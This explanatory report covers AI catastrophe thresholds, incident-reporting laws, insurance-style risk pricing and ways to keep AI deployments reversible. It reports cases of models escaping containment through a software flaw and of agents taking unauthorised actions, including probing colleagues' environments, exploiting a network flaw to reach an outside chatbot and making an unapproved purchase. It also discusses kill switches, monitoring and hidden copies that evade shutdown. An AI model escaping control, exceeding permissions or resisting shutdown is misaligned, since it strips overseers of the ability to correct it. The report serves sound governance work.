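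How a rule defines causation could matter as much as its numbers. Suppose a terrorist gets essential help from one company's chatbot, but could have got the same help from a rival's. Read literally, Anthropic's 2023 wording would not count this as a catastrophe caused by the model, because the attack would have happened without it. If the rival used the same wording, neither company would be responsible. California's SB 53 closes this gap. It excuses a developer if the information was publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source was another AI model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an early version of the RAISE Act had a stricter test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

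The reversibility column has the fewest entries. Any rule that counts deaths takes some account of reversibility, because deaths are irreversible. But the American laws treat $1 billion of damage the same whether insurers could make it good within a year or nobody could repair it. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to treating irreversible harm differently, though immediate harm also qualifies under it, even if it can be reversed.

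### No federal threshold yet

Congress had several chances to set a national threshold in 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. In July, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues, two from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

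The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face that month prompted further proposals. One House bill would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models to that act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

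None of this was law by the autumn. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If it passed with no severity threshold of its own, it would eliminate California's and New York's numerical thresholds without replacing them.

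### A slow harm and a near miss

Thresholds are easier to judge when applied to specific cases. One slow harm is the effect of chatbots on vulnerable people, such as ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues also cite a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to disempower the user, but that this share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

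SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not cover this harm, however large it became, because it doesn't arise from a single incident and talking to someone until they become ill isn't one of the three kinds of conduct they list. OpenAI's 2025 definition would probably exclude it too, since the harm builds up slowly and doctors can treat much of it. Google DeepMind's framework includes a capability level for harmful manipulation, but that level concerns what a model can do before release, not what has happened to its users.

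The EU AI Act comes closest to covering such cases, because serious harm to one person's health is enough to meet its threshold. But someone must first show that the chatbot led to the harm, which is impossible from a single conversation. A regulator might therefore receive a few reports of individual cases and never see the pattern.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little damage, is a good test of how the rules treat near misses. Under SB 53, loss of control or theft of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage isn't enough, although Gomez and colleagues quote a parallel definition in the law's whistleblower section that mentions property.

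One part of SB 53's definition doesn't require any harm. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This might cover some escapes. But the models in the Hugging Face case got out through a software flaw, which isn't obviously deception, and lawyers could dispute what the test was designed to provoke. The EU AI Act would cover the case only if the intrusion did serious harm to property or broke data protection laws.

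The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the Hugging Face incident. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists loss of control and theft of model weights as reportable whether or not anyone is hurt. This covers near misses much better, but it also makes the definition of loss of control much more important. If reporting required an injury, a broad definition would do little harm because few cases would qualify. Without that requirement, the broadest reading would oblige developers to report every coding agent that ignored an instruction, and officials would have to find the next incident like Hugging Face among thousands of reports about deleted files.

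Even a well-drafted rule depends on somebody noticing the event. California's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident. Anthropic's January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months, so no deadline would have started until August. New York's deadline can start a little earlier, once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, but neither deadline puts pressure on a company that hasn't looked for incidents.

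All these rules also leave out military uses to some degree. The missile strike on the school in Minab killed more than twice as many people as the threshold in California's SB 53 requires, but that law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to military systems.

### When to raise the alarm

Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve international attention, and tested them on ten cases. Reviewers first check whether AI was a cause and whether the case is within scope. Some events then qualify automatically, without proof of harm: help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox, whether or not anyone has died.

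The remaining criteria cover how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has exposed a flaw that others share. Reviewers also judge incidents with the same root cause as a group, which allows the framework to catch the slow harm. The Hugging Face break-in would pass the gate for loss of control.

Under the framework, five of the ten cases warranted escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three warranted no international response. Those three included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case of military targeting. The framework excludes military targeting because existing rules also exclude it. The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause.

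There are two reasons to doubt the result for psychological harm. The case qualified for escalation under the framework because reviewers judged the cluster as a whole to be severe. But when they used the severity scale's written descriptions, the harm scored only 3 out of 5 in each category, because the descriptions don't fit distress or dependence well. Escalation required a 4, so the reviewers must have relied partly on their own judgement. Gomez and colleagues also designed both the criteria and the test, so an independent team might get different results.

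One proposal for handling harms that never stop is to borrow a method from banking. Banks expect some fraud every day, so they track the usual level and raise the alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company could do the same with signs of psychological harm. OpenAI reported a rate of 0.07%. If that rose to 0.09%, about 140,000 more people a week would show such signs. With a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points, the company would have to alert a regulator.

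Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but are not the same, so nobody can add or compare the figures.

A tolerance also needs a fixed baseline. If a company allows harm to rise by 15% a year and resets the baseline every January, harm that grows by 10% a year will never trigger an alarm, yet it will roughly double in seven years. This is the gradual failure that Christiano describes. And if the starting level is already unacceptable, watching for increases won't bring it down.

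European financial rules are a useful compromise between vague wording and very high figures. Banks judge computer failures against several thresholds at once, including more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users affected, more than 24 hours' duration, and more than €100,000 in costs. A data breach that caused documented distress to 10,000 people would fall far below California's figures, but thresholds like these could be set to include it.

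### How much risk may remain

A severity threshold identifies harms that are bad enough to matter without determining how unlikely they have to be. SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe but doesn't define either word numerically. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers set their own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable.

British safety law requires people who create a risk to reduce it to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The principle goes back to a 1949 case about a miner killed when a tunnel collapsed. They must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, even if the cost is somewhat greater than the benefit.

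Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds upper limits on risk. It generally regards a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, whatever the cost of reducing it. For an industrial accident that kills 50 people or more, the limit is one in 5,000 a year. California's threshold uses almost the same number of people but doesn't include a frequency.

Suppose a factory is exactly at that limit, and a new alarm would halve the chance of such an accident to one in 10,000 a year. On average, the alarm would save 0.005 lives a year, worth $50,000 at $10 million a life. If it costs $100,000 a year, the owner should probably buy it, because twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, but the owner can refuse if it costs $30 million a year.

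By the same arithmetic, a precaution that lowered the yearly chance of extinction by only one in a million would save 8,000 lives a year on average, worth $80 billion. Almost anything a laboratory could do would cost far less. But it would be hard to show that a precaution lowers the risk at all, and a company could use that uncertainty to refuse nearly everything. Carlsmith's original estimate of the risk, about one in 1,000 a year, is ten times the British limit for the public. A regulator who believed it would have to treat the risk as unacceptable, whatever a cost-benefit analysis showed.

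The June draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) instead ties acceptable risk mitigation to a frontier model's expected benefits. This takes into account the lives that AI medicine could save, which a limit on risk alone would ignore. But a test that only compares total benefits with total risks could let a company release a very useful model with a danger it could have removed for a few thousand dollars. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") would not allow that, because it requires companies to judge each precaution on its own cost.

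### Pricing disasters that have never happened

Applying any of these tests requires estimating how likely a disaster is and how much damage it would do, and there is no record of AI catastrophes on which to base those estimates. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the United States already has a method for making such estimates, which it uses for terrorism.

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme in which the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has used it to run a yearly data call, in which officials write a detailed scenario and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with the coordinates and wind speed specified. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a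 cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI. In the terrorism programme, all but the smallest insurers have to take part, and at least 90% of them respond. The exercise costs between $4 million and $7 million a year, which is very little for a government. Terrorism insurance now has a working market, although people thought the risk was uninsurable in late 2001.

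*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind the proposal. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on the historical record prices only the first kind. Writing scenarios helps identify some of the others, which underwriters can then quantify.

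In their simplest model, the expected yearly loss is the number of disasters expected in a year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose three AI disasters are possible, with yearly chances of one in 100, one in 500 and one in 1,000, and costs of $20 billion, $100 billion and $240 billion respectively. The expected loss is $640 million a year. But there is an 88% chance that none happens in the first ten years, and an insurer who looked only at that record would then estimate the expected loss at zero.

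Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and another to price them. A vivid story makes an event seem more likely than it is, and someone who has spent weeks on the details may be the worst person to judge its likelihood. They think underwriters would calm exaggerated fears as well as expose neglected ones, because each scenario would have to withstand questions from people used to having money at stake.

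The terrorism exercise supports only half of this plan. Insurers in the data call mainly estimate losses assuming the attack has happened. *Dark Speculation* also requires them to estimate how likely each disaster is, which is much harder. Insurers know what it would cost to rebuild a data centre, whatever destroyed it, so they could probably estimate the losses from an AI-assisted cyberattack fairly well, but they have no comparable knowledge of whether a model will try to escape.

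Like Apollo's scale, price is a poor measure of the worst outcomes because it combines how much damage a disaster does with how long it lasts and whether anyone can repair it. Insurance pays people to replace what they have lost, which works for a ruined port but not for a permanent loss of control. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be global and could trigger one another, and that an insurance programme large enough to cover them might be very different from today's. The pricing exercise would be most useful for what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, which covers most published scenarios.

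Insurers have been moving away from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to check how well their customers protected themselves. It recommends starting with a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one aviation workers use to report safety problems, because insurers need to know how often failures happen and what they cost. The database would be most useful if it included near misses like the one at Hugging Face, which the California and New York laws may not require developers to report.

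## Keeping deployment decisions reversible

The harm from a failing AI system continues until someone takes the system out of use, even if insurance pays for some of the damage and the law requires the developer to report the failure. How hard it is to take the system out of use depends largely on decisions people made when they deployed it.

### What it takes to undo a deployment

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs, and its pharmacists find that the system misses some. To withdraw the system, the hospital needs a way to stop it that works even when it is malfunctioning. The hospital also needs another way to check prescriptions, and staff who still know how to use it. It must be able to reach every copy of the system, including any inside software bought from another company. Someone must have the authority to switch the system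 off and a strong enough reason to accept longer waits at the pharmacy.

Even a quick withdrawal would do nothing for patients who had already taken the wrong drugs.

### From the laboratory to general release

The developer of the model behind the hospital's system probably released it in stages, first to its own staff on computers it controlled. OpenAI reversed a deployment at this first stage after a model designed to work for long periods took actions that its users had not authorised. IT Brief UK reports that the company halted access, added tests based on the incidents, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored access with restrictions. When OpenAI replayed some of the episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The company rated the actions that the safeguards missed as low-severity, including a failed attempt to get into other employees'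 computing environments.

That reversal was fairly easy because no customers were waiting for the model. But internal use can also do lasting damage. The new models that OpenAI's staff use have access to the company's source code and internal systems, so a model that tampered with the monitoring software could make later models harder to control.

Next, the developer offers the model to a few partners, including the hospital. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this with some models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The developer can still cut off access and call every partner to explain why.

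After general release, cutting off access is technically no harder, because the model still runs on computers the developer controls. But thousands of organisations may now rely on it. Rivals may also have copied some of its abilities by training their own models on its output, a method called distillation, and withdrawing the original would not affect those copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

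Finally, the developer might publish the model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The developer can later stop offering the model and publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. Users can also strip out the safeguards, which the committee says costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Releasing a model in stages has option value only if the results of one stage can change the developer's decision about the next. The developer may learn very little from a week-long release to friendly partners who report no problems.

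### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. After release, it relies more on alignment, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on investigating suspicious users afterwards. The fullest account is in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

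The review before internal use covers uses that a company's existing policy can miss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied the company's process for assessing catastrophic risks to models it had released, but only in some cases to models used internally.

OpenAI has built a central off switch for the research stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write an off switch into a program. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

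The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. According to The Next Web, a rule requires staff to stop a run if they cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes.

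A slow decision matters more when many agents work at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in two and a half hours.

Control Room also covers only research, so the figure doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a public product. The pauses of 2026 don't show this either, since they stopped training and evaluation, which no customer relied on.

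In September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its AI models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

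Such a rule protects people only if training makes the model follow it, and a model that recognises tests might accept shutdown during them but resist it elsewhere. Control Room works without the model's cooperation, but only on computers that OpenAI controls. If a copy escaped to other computers, the only protection left might be that it stops when told to.

### Limiting what a system can reach

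A system that can do less is also easier to withdraw. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting AI systems from the outside because researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, or how strong those capabilities would have to be. They consider a system's deployment context (its task and setting), its affordances (the tools and resources it can use), and its permissions (what it may do with them). For example, an agent might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts.

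The limits should be stricter when the stakes are higher. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before people had time to respond. They include critical infrastructure, many military uses and AI research itself in this category. An army might use one AI system to transcribe old documents and another to help choose targets, but only the targeting system would be in a high-stakes context. They would refuse some deployments, such as giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

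For other uses, they advise deployers to ask whether the system needs each tool, consider everything the tool would make possible, and grant only the permissions the task requires. The hospital's system needs permission to read prescriptions and flag problems, but not to change prescriptions, order drugs or browse the internet.

Permissions are more reliable when ordinary software enforces them. OpenAI's Operator agent made its unauthorised purchase even though the company had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions. A payment system that rejected any order without the customer's confirmation would have blocked the purchase whatever the agent did.

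If an agent asks for consent too often, most people will soon start approving its requests without reading them. If it takes 200 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 100 minutes. If only four of those actions are hard to undo, checking just those takes two minutes.

Stix and colleagues expect such limits to weaken over time. More access makes a system more useful, so companies and governments will be under pressure to grant it, and future systems might persuade people to grant it. Developers already delegate much AI research to their models, although Stix and colleagues consider this a high-stakes use. Limits can also fail by accident, as they did in Anthropic's four break-ins, so someone has to check what a system can actually reach as well as what it is supposed to reach.

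### Costly and impossible recoveries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) considers what to do if such limits fail. The framework uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible".

Recovery plans are only for events from which recovery is possible but extremely costly. If people could not regain control after an event, they have to prevent it or make changes in advance so that recovery would be possible, though still very costly. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from people. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no one can override through a network.

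During a loss of control, people may not know whether they can still regain it. Giving up on a recoverable situation would usually be a much worse mistake than trying to recover from a hopeless one, so they should normally follow the plan unless its measures would do enormous harm.

Gruetzemacher recommends different measures depending on whether an AI system is deliberately resisting people. If it isn't, and the trouble is that systems are interacting too quickly, automatic circuit breakers can separate them and then reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system is resisting, people would take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had confirmed the threat was gone. The table gives examples for three classes of severity.

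| Class | If the AI is resisting people | If the failure is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic off switches, checks by people |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

The most severe measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests using a measure only when the event would do about as much damage as the measure itself. If cutting off a country's networks for three days would cost $30 billion, its government should not cut them off to stop an AI system that would do $5 billion of damage. Preparing food and medical supplies for such a shutdown reduces the harm it would do and makes leaders more willing to order one when they need to.

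Containing the system may not be enough. It might have hidden copies of itself on household devices, with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system once people reconnect the networks. People would have to find those copies before lifting the restrictions.

The framework has serious gaps because it doesn't cover how to detect an event or confirm that it is real. Gruetzemacher says that shutting down critical infrastructure requires extremely high confidence in the threat, but concedes that people may not be able to reach such confidence quickly.

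### When people cannot manage without the system

Gruetzemacher and Control Room both propose that a circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. But disconnecting is safe only if people can manage without the system. The Fukushima reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat and melted once the cooling failed.

The hospital could have a similar problem. Suppose 20 pharmacists each used to check 100 prescriptions a day, and three years after buying the AI system the hospital employs only four. If it switches the system off, they can check 400 of the day's 2,000 prescriptions, and after a week 11,200 are waiting. A manager who knows the system makes dangerous mistakes might still reasonably leave it running. If the hospital had kept ten pharmacists, they could check the most urgent half, but it would have to pay six extra salaries every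 year to prepare for a failure that might never happen.

Gruetzemacher counts prolonged dependence as a form of accidental loss of control, because people may lose the skills they need or be unable to agree to switch the systems off. Circuit breakers are a poor remedy, since a dependent society would struggle to cope with a sudden disconnection. It would be better to rebuild fallbacks first and then withdraw the systems gradually.

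Dependence is also the main theme of the House committees' report, which examined the use of Chinese open-weight models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees warned that removing such models once they were entrenched would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (reported in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*).

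The estimate of several years comes from a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment American phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. For AI, the committees' chairmen say only that replacing adapted versions of a model "can take months of work". A company that knows which model it uses can probably replace it much faster than it could replace radio equipment on thousands of towers. But it may not know, because suppliers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If nobody has a list of the products that contain a model, months of work for each product could become years for the whole economy. The report therefore recommends an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in each product.

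### The case for open weights

The chairmen also warn that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This would hurt companies that wanted the next model, but those that had already downloaded an earlier one could keep using it. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, the people who rely on it can't suddenly lose access to it.

Open-weight models can make society more resilient. A hospital could keep one on its own computers as a fallback in case its main supplier withdrew a model, went bankrupt or had an outage. If organisations used a variety of open-weight models, one company's mistake would affect fewer of them at once. But a popular open-weight model can spread the same flaw to many organisations, and its developer cannot repair every copy.

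Open weights also let outsiders study a model's internal workings, run tests its developer would rather avoid, and check one another's results, all without the developer's permission. If the weights and transcripts from the 2026 break-ins had been public, outsiders could have done the reruns that changed Anthropic's explanation. Developers could instead give selected researchers secure access, which would avoid uncontrolled copies but let developers choose who examines their models.

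The case for publishing weights is weaker for dangerous models. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. Withholding it gave defenders those months to find and repair flaws, but anyone can now download a model with similar abilities.

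The chairmen want the United States to build its own open-weight models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them. American models might avoid dependence on China, but they couldn't be recalled after release either. Publishing weights is least risky when people have already used the model widely through its developer's own service and can download other models with similar abilities.

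### Who bears the risk, and who decides

Every limit on a system has a drawback. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staged release makes most people wait, including some patients who would benefit from the model. Spare pharmacists cost a hospital money that it could spend on treatment. These drawbacks are easiest to justify for systems whose failures nobody could undo.

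The people who gain from a release are often not those who would suffer from a permanent failure. Suppose a release would earn its developer $5 billion and benefit customers by $20 billion, but has a 4% chance of doing $1 trillion of lasting damage to other people. The expected damage is $40 billion, which exceeds the $25 billion in benefits, so the release is a bad idea overall. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, even if a court orders it to pay for all the damage. Its expected loss is therefore only $4 billion, and it profits on average by going ahead.

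Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This may be adequate for harms the company can repair and pay for. For larger harms, people outside the company also need a say, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules.

A national regulator would still represent only some of the people at risk. Stix and colleagues point out that a permanent loss of control could begin in one country and affect every other, which gives every country an interest in what the others deploy. But if every government had a veto, any one could block a system that might save lives elsewhere. Poorer countries might also accept more risk than richer ones, as poorer people do in Jones's models.

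A reasonable compromise is to give more people a say in decisions that are harder to undo. A developer could approve a trial on its own if it can end the trial without outside help. If hospitals or power companies will come to depend on a release, a regulator could decide whether to allow it and require them to keep a working fallback. Publishing the weights of a model that could do lasting damage abroad would need an agreement between governments, but no international body has the power to enforce such an agreement.
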